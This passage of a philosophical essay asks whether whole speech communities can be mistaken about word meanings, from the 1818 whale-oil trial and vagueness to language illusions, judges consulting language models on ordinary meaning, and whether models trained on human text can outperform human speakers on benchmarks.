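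New York required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil, so that nobody would buy contaminated oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that had not been inspected, and the inspector James Maurice sued him for the penalty of $25 a barrel. Judd answered that whales were not fish. His chief witness, Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified that a whale "is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers relied on common usage and scripture. The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. While Judd was seeking a new trial, the legislature limited the inspections to fish-liver oil. The judge denied him the new trial because he took the change to imply that the old law had covered whales.

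Zoologists have since clearly won the argument about what to call a whale. But they might have won it by correcting a false belief about whales, by correcting a false belief about the word "fish", or by getting people to use the word differently.

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020) report in *On Whales and Fish* that the jurors were following a well-established use of "fish" for creatures of the sea, which naturalists had shared for centuries. This use never covered oysters or crabs, so some resemblance to a typical fish mattered too. They also report that the jurors did not question that whales are mammals, so false beliefs about whales do not explain the verdict. The narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* is just as well informed. As Cyrus Patell recounts in a forum on the trial, he grants that whales have lungs and warm blood but defines the whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal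 tail".

To decide between the other two possibilities, Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña compare "fish" with "dead" and "fruit". Doctors once pronounced people dead who were cataleptic and could have revived, and some were buried alive. Everyone agrees that the doctors were wrong, though they followed the accepted signs of death, because speakers have always used "dead" for the real and irreversible end of life, whatever its signs turn out to be. But people can use "fruit" in a non-botanical sense without being mistaken. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties. The judges knew that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but they had no reason to give up the kitchen use of the word, and neither do cooks today. The New York jury was wrong if "fish" works like "dead", and right if it works like "fruit". Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think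 there is a case for each model and do not choose between them.

It would help to know what speakers say when they have all the facts, which is the test Putnam applied to Archimedes. The jurors had the facts and still called the whale a fish. It would also help to know whether speakers left it to zoologists to say what "fish" applied to, as they leave "elm" to people who know trees. The two sides at the trial disputed this. Burnett (2009) describes four groups with rival claims to know what a whale was: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and the merchants who dealt in oil. Some merchants treated whale oil and fish oil as being as different as molasses and sugar. The philosopher Phillips suggests that the jury may have erred by following the general public when the merchants were the relevant speakers, but that would be a mistake about whose usage counted, not one the whole community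 shared.

It also matters whether "fish", like "gold", referred to a natural group all along. Apparently it didn't. According to Leiden University's *PhD candidate Didi van Trijp researches when is a fish a fish* (2021), a salmon is genetically closer to a camel than to a lamprey, so a group defined by common descent that included salmon and lampreys would also have to include camels, whales and humans. In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré finds the dictionary definition of fish as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills no better. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the sea, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. He concludes that whales were fish until educated speakers stopped calling them fish, and that they no longer are.

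This seems the best account of most speakers in 1818. The main evidence against it is that people who gave up calling whales fish thought they were correcting an error. But people can have this impression whichever way they classify something. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña retell a story about islanders who use "ave" for birds, the only flying things they know. If they first see an aeroplane in the sky, they call it an ave and conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one on the ground, they decide that it isn't an ave and that aves are not the only things that fly. Either way, they don't think they have changed what the word means.

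*Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, by contrast, argues that speakers regard their language as a practice extended over time, and defends the habit of reading later developments back into the words of earlier speakers. On this view, the jurors could have been wrong about "fish" because of how their great-grandchildren would use the word. A system that corrected them in 1818 would have had to foresee how English would develop. On Dupré's account, the system would have been wrong about the word "fish", even though it was right that whales have lungs.

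Yet his account also allows for a collective error today. He suspects that most people believe scientists discovered that whales are not fish, but he thinks no scientist "except, perhaps, a linguist" could discover what a fish is. If he is right on both points, most people apply the word correctly but are wrong about why it applies.

### "Funny" and "polite"

A joke has no hidden chemistry that could show that everybody who laughs at it is wrong. Philosophers call words such as "funny" response-dependent, because the responses of people help to settle what they are true of. A simple version of the idea is:

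*x* is funny if and only if *x* tends to amuse suitable people in suitable circumstances

Whether something is gold doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. We could all call pyrite gold for a thousand years without making it gold. But if a joke delights everyone who hears it, year after year and in every mood, it is hard to see what could make it unfunny. "Polite" works in a similar way, except that the relevant response is to treat something as good manners. If everyone in a country slurps soup to compliment the cook, and takes slurping as a compliment, a visitor who says that slurping there has always been rude is wrong about what is polite in that country.

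"Suitable people in suitable circumstances" still leaves some room for a shared mistake. An audience may fail to laugh because the hall is freezing, or because nobody yet expects women to tell jokes. Later audiences may find the same act hilarious and say it was funny all along. A system that could predict people's reactions might identify a joke as funny before anyone else did. But if its prediction differed from their settled reaction, the prediction would be wrong. Step 2 is much stronger here than for gold, because a community can be wrong only by the standard of how its own members would respond.

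### The last grain of a heap

Some words are hard to apply even when everybody knows all the relevant facts. Ten thousand grains of sand in a pile make a heap, and one grain does not. If removing a single grain never turned a heap into something else, 9,999 removals would leave a heap of one grain. So it seems one removal must make the difference, but no speaker could say which.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds in *Vagueness* (1994) that, for a pile of a given shape, there is some number *n* such that *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 do not. In his view, English speakers have fixed *n* by the way they use "heap", but they cannot know what it is.

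Williamson's main argument for the sharp boundary is logical. Suppose that "this is a heap", said of a borderline pile, is neither true nor false. Since the sentence is true if and only if the pile is a heap, the pile isn't a heap. Since the sentence is false if and only if the pile is not a heap, the pile is also not *not* a heap. Williamson would rather accept a boundary we can't locate than this contradiction.

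He explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge in general requires a margin for error. Suppose the boundary for "heap" lies at 74 grains and you believe this. If people had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 73 or 75, but you would not have noticed and would still have believed it was 74. Your belief is therefore true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

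To make the hidden boundary more plausible, Williamson imagines English speakers who know everything relevant to the use of the word "heap", including where its boundary lies if there is one. As someone removes the grains one at a time, we ask each speaker whether there is still a heap. They all begin by answering yes, and each must stop at some point. They might stop at different points if the word leaves them some discretion, so we instruct them to say yes as few times as they properly can. Now, he argues, they will all stop at the same grain, suggesting a boundary that we could not see.

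A system that knew every fact about usage, including how often and how hesitantly people had called each pile a heap, would still need a rule for getting from these facts to the boundary between heaps and non-heaps. Williamson thinks that meaning may depend on use in a way too chaotic for anyone to survey. The system would at least notice small changes in usage that speakers miss, but without the rule it could not tell how those changes moved the boundary.

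If the system somehow found the boundary, the argument would first run into trouble at step 3, which requires the speakers to be mistaken. People who have no opinion about the last grain are ignorant rather than mistaken, and a system could add to their knowledge without correcting them. But many speakers do hold the more general opinion that one grain can never make the difference. If Williamson is right, this opinion is a collective error about "heap", and step 2 is false for that word as well.

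Most philosophers who reject Williamson's view object that usage doesn't fix any such boundary. People hesitate, disagree and change their minds over a wide range of piles, and nothing in this behaviour seems to favour 74 grains over 73. "Gold" does have a basis for a boundary, since atoms of gold differ from all other atoms. Even Putnam, who thinks that the world helps to fix what words are true of, remarks that "tree" has many borderline cases, and that the line between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself fuzzy. Williamson can reply that a fact may depend on other facts without our being able to see how. That is true, but it gives us no reason to believe that usage does fix a number, so the logical argument has to provide that reason on its own.

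The thought experiment does not supply another one. If there is no hidden boundary, there may also be no last pile at which the omniscient speakers can *properly* say yes. "Properly" is vague too, so two of them could stop at different grains without either disobeying the instruction. Without a hidden boundary, a system with a complete record of usage would know everything there was to know about where heaps end, and it could report exactly where people begin to hesitate.

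### Lewis on eligible meanings

Lewis, too, thought that a word is vague because its speakers have never decided among its many possible boundaries. But he thought meaning depends on more than usage. He preferred adding to quadding because adding is the more natural meaning, and he extended this reasoning to words in general. More natural meanings pick out things that are really alike, and he called them more *eligible*.

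In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), Lewis used this idea to explain how everyone could be wrong. Suppose that words meant whatever made as much as possible of what people say true. Things in the world can be sorted in so many ways that some bizarre set of meanings would nearly always make a consistent body of beliefs true, so a community could hardly ever be mistaken about anything. Lewis concluded that the correct meanings must do more than fit what people say.

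Suppose English speakers have called a million lumps "gold", and 10,000 of them were pyrite or alloys that fooled everybody. If "gold" means the element with 79 protons in each atom, those 10,000 uses were false. Every use would be true if "gold" meant the element plus exactly those 10,000 lumps. This second meaning fits usage better, but it is far less eligible, because those lumps have little in common with one another or with gold. On Lewis's view, "gold" therefore means the element, and the community has made 10,000 mistakes.

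An outsider who knew both the record of usage and enough chemistry could work this out, even if no speaker had. The outsider could not overrule speakers about "bachelor" in the same way. The class of men who have never married isn't especially natural, but no more natural class comes close to fitting how people use the word. The outsider also could not find the exact number of grains at which a pile becomes a heap, because a pile of 74 grains is no more like other heaps than a pile of 73 is.

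In harder cases the outsider would also have to know how badly a natural meaning can fit speakers' usage and still be the correct one, and Lewis didn't say how to measure this. On a view that Taylor sets out, there may not even be a single scale of naturalness, because people with different interests can sort the same things in different, equally legitimate ways. Someone who knew all about whales and every use of "fish" up to 1818 might still be unable to say whether the anatomists' meaning was so much better than the fishmongers' that the jury was wrong.

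## What speakers do not know about their own language

An outsider could correct English speakers about gold because the speakers lacked a fact about the world. Speakers can also be ignorant about English itself. Step 2 seems right about "bachelor" partly because almost anyone can explain the word. But people speak according to many patterns that they could not explain, and they describe some of them wrongly.

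English speakers follow a rule for the word "ever" that few adults could state. They say "nobody has ever complained" but not "everybody has ever complained", and even a ten-year-old would notice the mistake. Roughly, "ever" needs a negative word such as "no" in a position that governs the rest of the sentence, though questions and a few other settings also allow it. "No shareholders that the executives misled have ever filed a suit" is therefore good English, but "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit" is not, because its "no" belongs only to the clause about the executives.

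Someone who uses "ever" correctly but cannot state this rule has tacit knowledge of it. A linguist who can state it also has explicit knowledge. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) call the ability to analyze language in this way metalinguistic ability. They note that it depends on the ability to speak and that people acquire it later.

The linguist knows something most speakers don't, but she doesn't contradict them. She tests her rule against the sentences they accept and reject, and changes it if it doesn't fit. Step 3 requires speakers to be mistaken, but here they are only ignorant, as with the last grain of a heap. The best candidates for a real mistake are sentences that nearly everybody seems to misunderstand.

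### The head injury sentence

The most famous of these is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which goes back to Wason and Reich (1979), in *A verbal illusion*. Most people take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, however trivial it seems. But compare "No missile is too small to be banned", which has the same structure. A missile that is too small to be banned is so small that nobody should ban it. The sentence denies that there are any such missiles, so even the smallest is a candidate for a ban. In general:

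No *X* is too *Y* to be *Z*-ed = there is no *X* so *Y* that one should not *Z* it

Taken literally, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that we should ignore every head injury, however trivial. This is bad advice and also a strange thought, because it treats triviality as a possible reason not to ignore an injury, when it is normally a reason to ignore one. People who say it mean "No head injury is too trivial to be treated".

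Even specialists do not quite agree on the literal meaning. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, take it to mean that we should ignore head injuries, whereas Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, take it to mean that we can. The second reading seems closer, because a missile that is not too small to be banned might still escape a ban for some other reason.

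The usual reading is very common. When people have to complete "No head injury is too trivial to be ___", about 80% of the time they write "ignored" or something similar, according to Paape, in *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans*. Amouyal and his colleagues tested comprehension more directly. They showed native English speakers sentences of this type one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then gave them five seconds to answer a question such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" Each person saw only one sentence, so nobody could learn the trick. For this question the researchers counted "yes" as correct, and over all the sentences of this type people were correct 28.0% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so most people had not simply lost the thread. They had understood the opposite. (The figure may exaggerate this a little, since a late answer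 counted as wrong and some people may have answered from what they know about head injuries.)

On the same sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83% and its o3 scored 64%. A high score does not prove that a model worked out the literal meaning, so GPT-5's result does not show that it understands this kind of English far better than its speakers do. A Gemma model with only one billion weights scored 65%, slightly more than o3, while a Llama model with 90 billion scored 43%. If "yes" was usually the right answer, a model that merely leaned towards "yes" would have done well. Earlier models had not mastered the construction. Zhang and her colleagues found that the four they tested, from BERT to GPT-3, mostly resisted the illusion, but that adding "not" before "be ignored" made the models prefer the sentences that make no literal sense to those that do.

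The scores also assume that the literal meaning is the right one.

### A misreading or an idiom?

On one view, people misread the sentence. Its meaning follows from the meanings of its words and the rules for combining them, and speakers settled both by how they use other sentences, including the one about missiles. If so, nearly every English speaker who met the sentence before anyone compared the two had a false belief about what it meant, and an outsider could have corrected them all by pointing to their own usage.

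The other verdict is that the sentence now means what people take it to mean. Many Americans say "I could care less" to mean that they couldn't, and it would be pedantic to insist that they have all misunderstood themselves. Some linguists similarly propose that speakers store "No *X* is too *Y* to *Z*" as a unit with its own meaning, in which the last verb is understood as negated. If they are right, most of the 72% of answers marked wrong in the experiment were correct, and most of the 83% that GPT-5 was credited with were mistakes.

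Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, compares this proposal with two accounts in which the sentence keeps its literal meaning. In the first, readers process the sentence shallowly. They notice a negative word, attach it to "ignored" because this makes sense, and never work out what the whole sentence means. In the second, readers apply the grammar but also allow for mistakes by the writer. They conclude that the writer must have meant something like "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored", and may not notice that they have corrected the sentence.

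These accounts have different consequences for step 2. Shallow readers are wrong about what the sentence means. Readers who repair it may be wrong about which sentence the writer produced or intended, but they are usually right about what the writer meant, since hardly anyone writes such a sentence to recommend neglecting head injuries. If the phrase is an idiom, only people who insist on the literal meaning are wrong.

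Paape tried to choose between the accounts by testing language models from the Pythia series, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. He gave them 64 openings in several versions, such as "No detail is too small to be", and sorted their 50 most likely continuations into positive ones like "noticed" and negative ones like "missed". Smaller models favoured positive continuations, consistent with a literal reading. Larger models shifted towards negative ones, though less than people do, and the largest, with 12 billion weights, may have begun to shift back.

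This is roughly what one would expect if the phrase is a rare idiom that only models with enough capacity pick up. But the larger models also became more negative after "This detail is not too small to be", which nobody considers an idiom, so they may just have been relying more on a crude association with the nearby "not". Paape also argues that because models trained only to predict text cannot reason about other people's slips, we need not assume that humans do so to explain the illusion. This is less convincing, because the models learned from human writing. If people produce and accept these sentences by repairing them, that writing contains the results, which a model could copy without repairing anything itself.

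The three accounts also make nearly the same predictions about people, as Paape acknowledges. All three imply, for example, that a more sensible non-literal reading will make the illusion stronger. How speakers react when shown the missile sentence seems more relevant, because corrections are part of usage. Someone who then says "Oh, I read it wrongly" was following a rule and slipped, while someone who understands the comparison and still insists that the head injury sentence is fine as it stands is treating it as an idiom. Paape reports that the illusion often resists correction, which gives some support to the idiom account. But people might also resist because the literal reading is hard to keep in mind, and the two kinds of resistance are difficult to tell apart.

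### Mistakes that speakers take back

Other illusions give clearer results. In a quick test people often accept the bad sentence about shareholders quoted above, with its misplaced "ever", but they usually reject it when they have time to think. Zhang and her colleagues discuss another example, "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds normal until you try to say what it means. It could mean that people have gone more often than I have, or that others have gone and I haven't, but as it stands the sentence compares a number of people with nothing. Someone who accepts it wrongly believes that it has a clear meaning.

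People also make the reverse mistake of rejecting grammatical sentences. "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" sounds like gibberish, but it obeys the ordinary rules and means that the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. Amouyal and his colleagues asked questions about such sentences, such as whom the student liked. People answered this type of question correctly 32.3% of the time and GPT-5 98% of the time. Nobody disputes the right answer. The readers saw each word for less than half a second and could not look back, so the difference reflects limited memory and time much more than ignorance of English.

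A whole community could make these mistakes, so step 2 is false if it covers people's first reactions. A defender would naturally restrict it to what speakers would accept after reflection, with paper, time and someone to point out the relevant comparisons. This version is much more plausible, but it no longer supports step 4, because speakers may never reflect on a given sentence. A system might then be right about the sentence's meaning while all of them were wrong, though not if they reflected properly and still disagreed.

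### How people describe their own speech

People can be wrong about how they pronounce words. In the 1960s the American linguist William Labov compared New Yorkers' reports of their speech with recordings of it. He checked whether they pronounced the "r" after a vowel, as in "car", which was more prestigious than dropping it. Of those who pronounced it no more than 30% of the time in formal speech, 62% reported that they normally pronounced it. Most of them seemed to hear in their own speech the sound they were aiming at, and Labov did not think they were lying.

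Trudgill's *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich* describes a stricter version of the test. He had surveyed a random sample of 60 people in Norwich in the summer of 1968, and half of them took the test. They heard twelve words, each in two or more pronunciations, and marked the one closest to how they normally said the word. Trudgill compared their choices with their casual speech. People "over-reported" if they claimed a more prestigious pronunciation than they used, and "under-reported" if they claimed a less prestigious one.

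| Vowel sound in | Men: over / under / accurate (%) | Women: over / under / accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "tune" | 0 / 6 / 94 | 29 / 7 / 64 |
| "ear" | 22 / 50 / 28 | 68 / 14 / 18 |
| "road" | 12 / 54 / 34 | 25 / 18 / 57 |
| "face" | 22 / 28 / 50 | 43 / 0 / 57 |

About 30 people took the test, so each percentage is based on only a few of them, and a single word often represented a whole class of words. Even so, the errors followed a pattern. Women tended to claim the prestigious form, while many men claimed a rougher one than they used. Trudgill's informants made remarks like "I talk horrible", but when he pressed them, some admitted that they would not really want to change, because their friends would think them foolish or disloyal. He concluded that working-class speech had a hidden prestige, especially for men.

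For the vowel in "ear", only 23% of the whole Norwich group described their own speech accurately. Anyone with the recordings would have known better than most of the speakers how they pronounced the word. This knowledge about the language concerns pronunciation, not what words mean. But people might misreport how they apply a word in the same way, by describing the use they approve of. The imagined English speakers who explain "bachelor" as "never married" but still call widowers bachelors would be making the same kind of mistake about a word's meaning that Labov's New Yorkers made about their pronunciation.

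If a system discovered this, speakers could learn something true and surprising about what they do. But it would not follow that "bachelor" covers widowers, because speakers' explanations are part of usage too, and speakers who saw the evidence might decide they had been speaking carelessly. The New Yorkers would probably have said the same about their missing "r".

### Language models as linguists

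A system could learn more about these patterns than speakers know only if it could both use and analyse a language. Beguš and his colleagues tested whether models could analyse language in a 2025 revision of their paper. They gave four models 30 new problems in each of four areas. Three linguistics graduate students marked the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. The best model was o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

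One task used sentences with two possible structures, such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". This can mean that Eliza wanted someone to throw a woman out or that she wanted to be rid of a plaster cast. The models had to say whether each sentence was ambiguous and draw a tree diagram for each structure. They nearly always recognised the ambiguity, which proves little because every sentence was ambiguous. The diagrams were harder, and the students accepted 63% of o1's but no more than 33% of any other model's.

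Two further tasks covered phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind, and words that move, as "when" moves to the front in "When do you think she will arrive?" o1 scored 87% and 93% on the diagrams for these tasks, while no other model scored much above a third.

In the last task, the researchers made up 30 tiny languages of 40 words each, so that no model could have seen the answers. In one of them, sounds like "f", "s" and "z" became long between two vowels, and o1 stated this rule correctly. GPT-4 identified the lengthening but tied it to unstressed vowels, although the words had no stress marks. o1 identified where the rule applied in 19 of the 30 languages, while the other models did so in fewer than one in seven.

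Most English speakers could not do any of this. Their knowledge of the language is tacit, so they can understand a sentence perfectly without being able to draw its tree. By this measure, a model that is now two years old already had more explicit knowledge of English grammar than the average speaker. But the students marked its work against analyses that linguists had already developed, in one theory of syntax. Beguš and his colleagues leave open whether a model could find an analysis that no human has thought of. The test also covered sentence structure and sounds but not the meanings of words, so it gives no direct evidence that a model could correct speakers about what words mean.

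### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

Courts do ask what words mean. In the trampoline case, *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the trial court ruled for the insurer on the ground that the accident did not arise from "landscaping", according to Branch's opinion for the appeal court (2024). The appeal court upheld the result without deciding what the word means. According to Colorado Lawyer, it was enough that Snell had denied in his insurance application that he built any recreational or playground equipment. Judge Newsom's remarks about ChatGPT therefore did not affect the outcome.

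Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reason for thinking the answer might be useful. He argued that models learn from an enormous range of writing, "from the highest-minded to the lowest", and so may be able to predict how ordinary people ordinarily use a word. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained", because the issue was whether a robber physically restrains someone by threatening them with a gun. He then described models more modestly, as a possible supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

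*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites survey evidence that dictionaries do not always capture how ordinary people understand legal texts, and notes that running a survey for every disputed word is impractical. US Chief Justice John Roberts has suggested that the most useful method would be to ask a hundred ordinary speakers what the text means. A model that could reliably predict the result of such a poll would save much of the work of running one.

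*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that Newsom's query assumes there is one correct answer. English speakers may not have settled whether a park's ban on "vehicles" includes an ambulance. If they haven't, a model that answers with a confident yes or no would misrepresent the language. The paper also describes a different kind of query, by Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. In an animal-cruelty case, he tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog would be harmed if left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. Everyone in the case knew what "harm" meant, so the answer could at most have shown what people believe about dogs and heat.

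Purushothama and his colleagues compared models with a survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States. The survey covered 138 disputed insurance claims and collected an average of about 30 answers for each. In one claim, a man's car insurance covered accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damaged his satellite navigation device. The researchers gave 15 models the same claims and asked whether the policy covered the loss, as ordinary speakers would understand the crucial word. They asked each question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no?" to "no or yes?" or by asking whether the man was *not* covered.

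The model stuck to one verdict throughout in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim. Three models gave the same verdict on every claim when asked the plainest question. The researchers worry that a lawyer could try different wordings until a model gave the desired answer. GPT-4 agreed most with the public. It matched the majority in 83% of the claims after the researchers used the survey to choose the most favourable cut-off for its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

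These results count against these particular models more than against the idea. Most of the models were small, several had no tuning for answering questions, and even GPT-4 is several generations old. Some of the nine wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too, and only the models had to answer all nine. But the results show that training on a vast amount of text does not by itself make a system a reliable source on ordinary meaning. Purushothama and his colleagues suggest one reason. When a model answers a direct question about a word, it is likely to draw more on what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries and online arguments, than on how they use it. If so, it may repeat the errors that people make when they describe their own language.

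### Correcting a judge and correcting the public

In one of the 138 claims, an artist named Belinda fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". Only 17% of respondents thought she was covered. GPT-4 strongly favoured the view that she was.

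Suppose that a judge gives the same answer as GPT-4 and that a better model predicts the public's answer. If the judge changes his mind, the model's prediction has corrected him about how ordinary people understand the policy. He can be wrong about this because he is only one speaker among millions, and his time among lawyers may have affected how he reads the policy. Anyone who doubts the prediction can run the survey. For a correction of this kind, the model has to predict the public's answer better than the judge could with a dictionary and his own sense of the language, in cases where nobody knows that answer beforehand.

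Suppose that GPT-4, given the survey results, had kept its answer and added that the 83% who did not find Belinda covered had misunderstood the words. Another survey could not support this claim, but other evidence about what English speakers do might. The respondents might have read the policy in a hurry and overlooked a clause, or let their opinion of people who fill bathtubs with paint influence their reading. They might also call paint "water" in a dozen similar cases. If they were shown this evidence, as Wason and Reich's readers can be shown the missile sentence, many of them might agree that they had been wrong. But if they considered all of it carefully and still said that the policy does not mean a tub of paint, the model would be wrong about what the policy means, though it might be right about what the insurer should have written.

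## Whether a system trained on human language can outperform human speakers

A model that corrected a judge about the ordinary meaning of a word would understand some part of English better than the judge does, even if the correction only reflected what the public already thinks. If it could correct every living speaker about at least one word, it would be natural to say that it understood English better than any of them. Step 3 leaves out this possibility because it compares the system only with speakers as a group.

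How much this omission matters depends on whether systems can outperform individual speakers. The best-known early claims that they can do this were based on two sets of test questions.

### The scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) are collections of English questions with answer keys, which researchers used to rank systems on public leaderboards. SuperGLUE has ten tasks. In BoolQ, for example, the system answers a yes-or-no question about a short passage. In WiC ("word in context"), it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The leaderboards also list a human score, which by 2023 had fallen to 23rd place on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE.

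*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) investigated where the human scores came from. The table shows six of the tasks and the best score among the five top-ranked systems on each.

| Task | People | Best system | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | majority of 5 workers, 100 questions |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | majority of 4 native speakers, 166 questions |
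| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | crowdworkers earning $3.60 an hour |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | majority of 5 workers, 500 questions |
| COPA | 100.0 | 99.4 | majority of 5 workers, 100 questions |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | average of individuals, 300 questions |

Systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks, but systems and people were seldom tested on the same questions. On BoolQ, systems answered every test question, while people answered only about 3% of them. The best system led by only 3.4 points, and the human score of 89 on 100 questions could easily be off by six points in either direction by chance.

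Some of the people also had little reason to try hard. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the large gap on ReCoRD, a reading task. Nobody has reported what the MultiRC workers earned. But pay can't explain the BoolQ result, because those workers earned $23.75 an hour.

The answer keys contained mistakes too. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "yes" as the correct answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. In a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "mass of the object" counts as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses marks on such questions, but a system may not, because its developers had trained it on many other examples of the same task, and it could pick up regularities that have nothing to do with understanding. In several tests of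 whether one sentence follows from another, systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the workers who wrote the questions had tended to put words like "not" into the sentences that didn't follow. ChatGPT, which had no special training for these tasks, scored only 58 on COPA, where people scored 100.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the best systems score close together above the human score and the test does little to distinguish them. The 2026 studies discussed below use newer questions about hints, irony and languages other than standard English.

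### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Those scores would have seemed paradoxical even if they had been fair, because the systems learned English from people. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why there is no paradox. In the model, people observe some facts, form beliefs about the rest and write down answers to questions. A computer never observes the facts and learns only to predict what people write. If just one person writes down everything she has observed, and the computer generalises from those observations exactly as she does, it will give all her answers, including the wrong ones. Cunningham then describes five ways in which the computer can do better.

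**Noise.** People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A system that always gives the most common answer avoids these lapses. Suppose that five people read a sentence and that each of them, independently, has an 80% chance of understanding it. The chance that at least three of them understand it is:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942

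A system that copied the majority would therefore be right 94.2% of the time and would beat each of the five people it learned from. The human score on WiC is also 80%, averaged across individuals. If five people had voted on each question instead, and their mistakes had been independent, the human score would have been about 94%, far above that of any system. In practice it would probably have been lower, because people tend to get the same questions wrong.

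The effect reverses when most people are wrong. In the experiment with sentences like the one about head injuries, readers gave the literal meaning 28% of the time. If the literal meaning is correct, and five readers each have an independent 28% chance of finding it, a majority of them will find it only 13.8% of the time. A system that copied the majority would do worse than the average reader.

People mostly write about what they know, so a system that predicts what people write will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. This also affects vocabulary, because speakers rely on experts to know exactly what some words apply to, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. A system can learn from what tree experts, jewellers and sailors have written, and so acquire a vocabulary that no single speaker has. This works only if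 the people who write most about a subject know most about it. Cunningham points out that the system will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. If experts also wrote down their guesses about subjects outside their fields, the system might average knowledge with guesswork and do worse than each expert in her own field.

**Interpolation.** A system can combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. Suppose that a letter's friendliness depends only on its greeting and its sign-off, and that their effects add up. Ann and Ben both know that a letter with a warm greeting and a warm sign-off scores 15 for friendliness. Only Ann knows that changing to a cold greeting lowers the score to 9, and only Ben knows that changing to a cold sign-off lowers it to 11. Neither can work out the score when both are cold. A system that has read what they both wrote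 can subtract 6 points for the cold greeting and 4 for the cold sign-off, which leaves 5. Cunningham gives a more abstract example with the same structure. He suggests that a model might similarly translate between two languages even if no one speaks both, though he knew of no explicit test of this.

A system with different priors may generalise from the same evidence differently from people, and sometimes better. If astronomers' records contained a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, a model trained to predict the records might reproduce it. The model might follow that cycle if asked to complete a record of where astronomers *observed* Venus on 16 June, but if asked where Venus will be on that date, it would answer as an astronomer would. Cunningham had no clear case of a language model beating people in this way. To test for this with words, we could have a model continue ordinary sentences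 about widowers and see whether it uses "bachelor", instead of asking it for a definition.

Recognising a clear summary is easier than writing one. When developers train a model on people's ratings, it can learn from this tacit knowledge to produce what people can only recognise. In one experiment that Cunningham cites, people preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the same criteria.

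### When the speakers supply the answer key

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. A system's errors can be smaller than:

1. people's errors on average
2. the error of the average human answer
3. the errors of the best single person
4. the errors of whoever does best on each question

He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first three, and that the fourth is the interesting one. He doubts the fourth is possible for interpreting language, because he thinks a sentence has a certain meaning if and only if the average person believes it does.

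If he is right about that, the second grade is out of reach too. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about what English expressions mean, and the right answer is always the one most speakers give. The best speaker agrees with the majority on 970 of them. A system that agreed on all 1,000 would beat her by 30 marks, and most other people by more. But the majority's answers also score 1,000 by definition, so the system can match the community's verdicts but cannot improve on them. It also could not beat a combined score that used the best speaker on each question, because somebody always gives the majority's answer.

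Sometimes this ceiling is only a result of how answers are marked. If the ancient Greeks had set a test on which lumps were gold and marked it by majority vote, a modern chemist would have lost marks for correct answers. Cunningham makes the same point about photographs: people who label them sometimes see a dog where there isn't one, so a system that seemed to make a mistake might have been correct. Researchers could find out by photographing scenes in which they already know whether there is a dog, but they have no such independent check for the word "bachelor".

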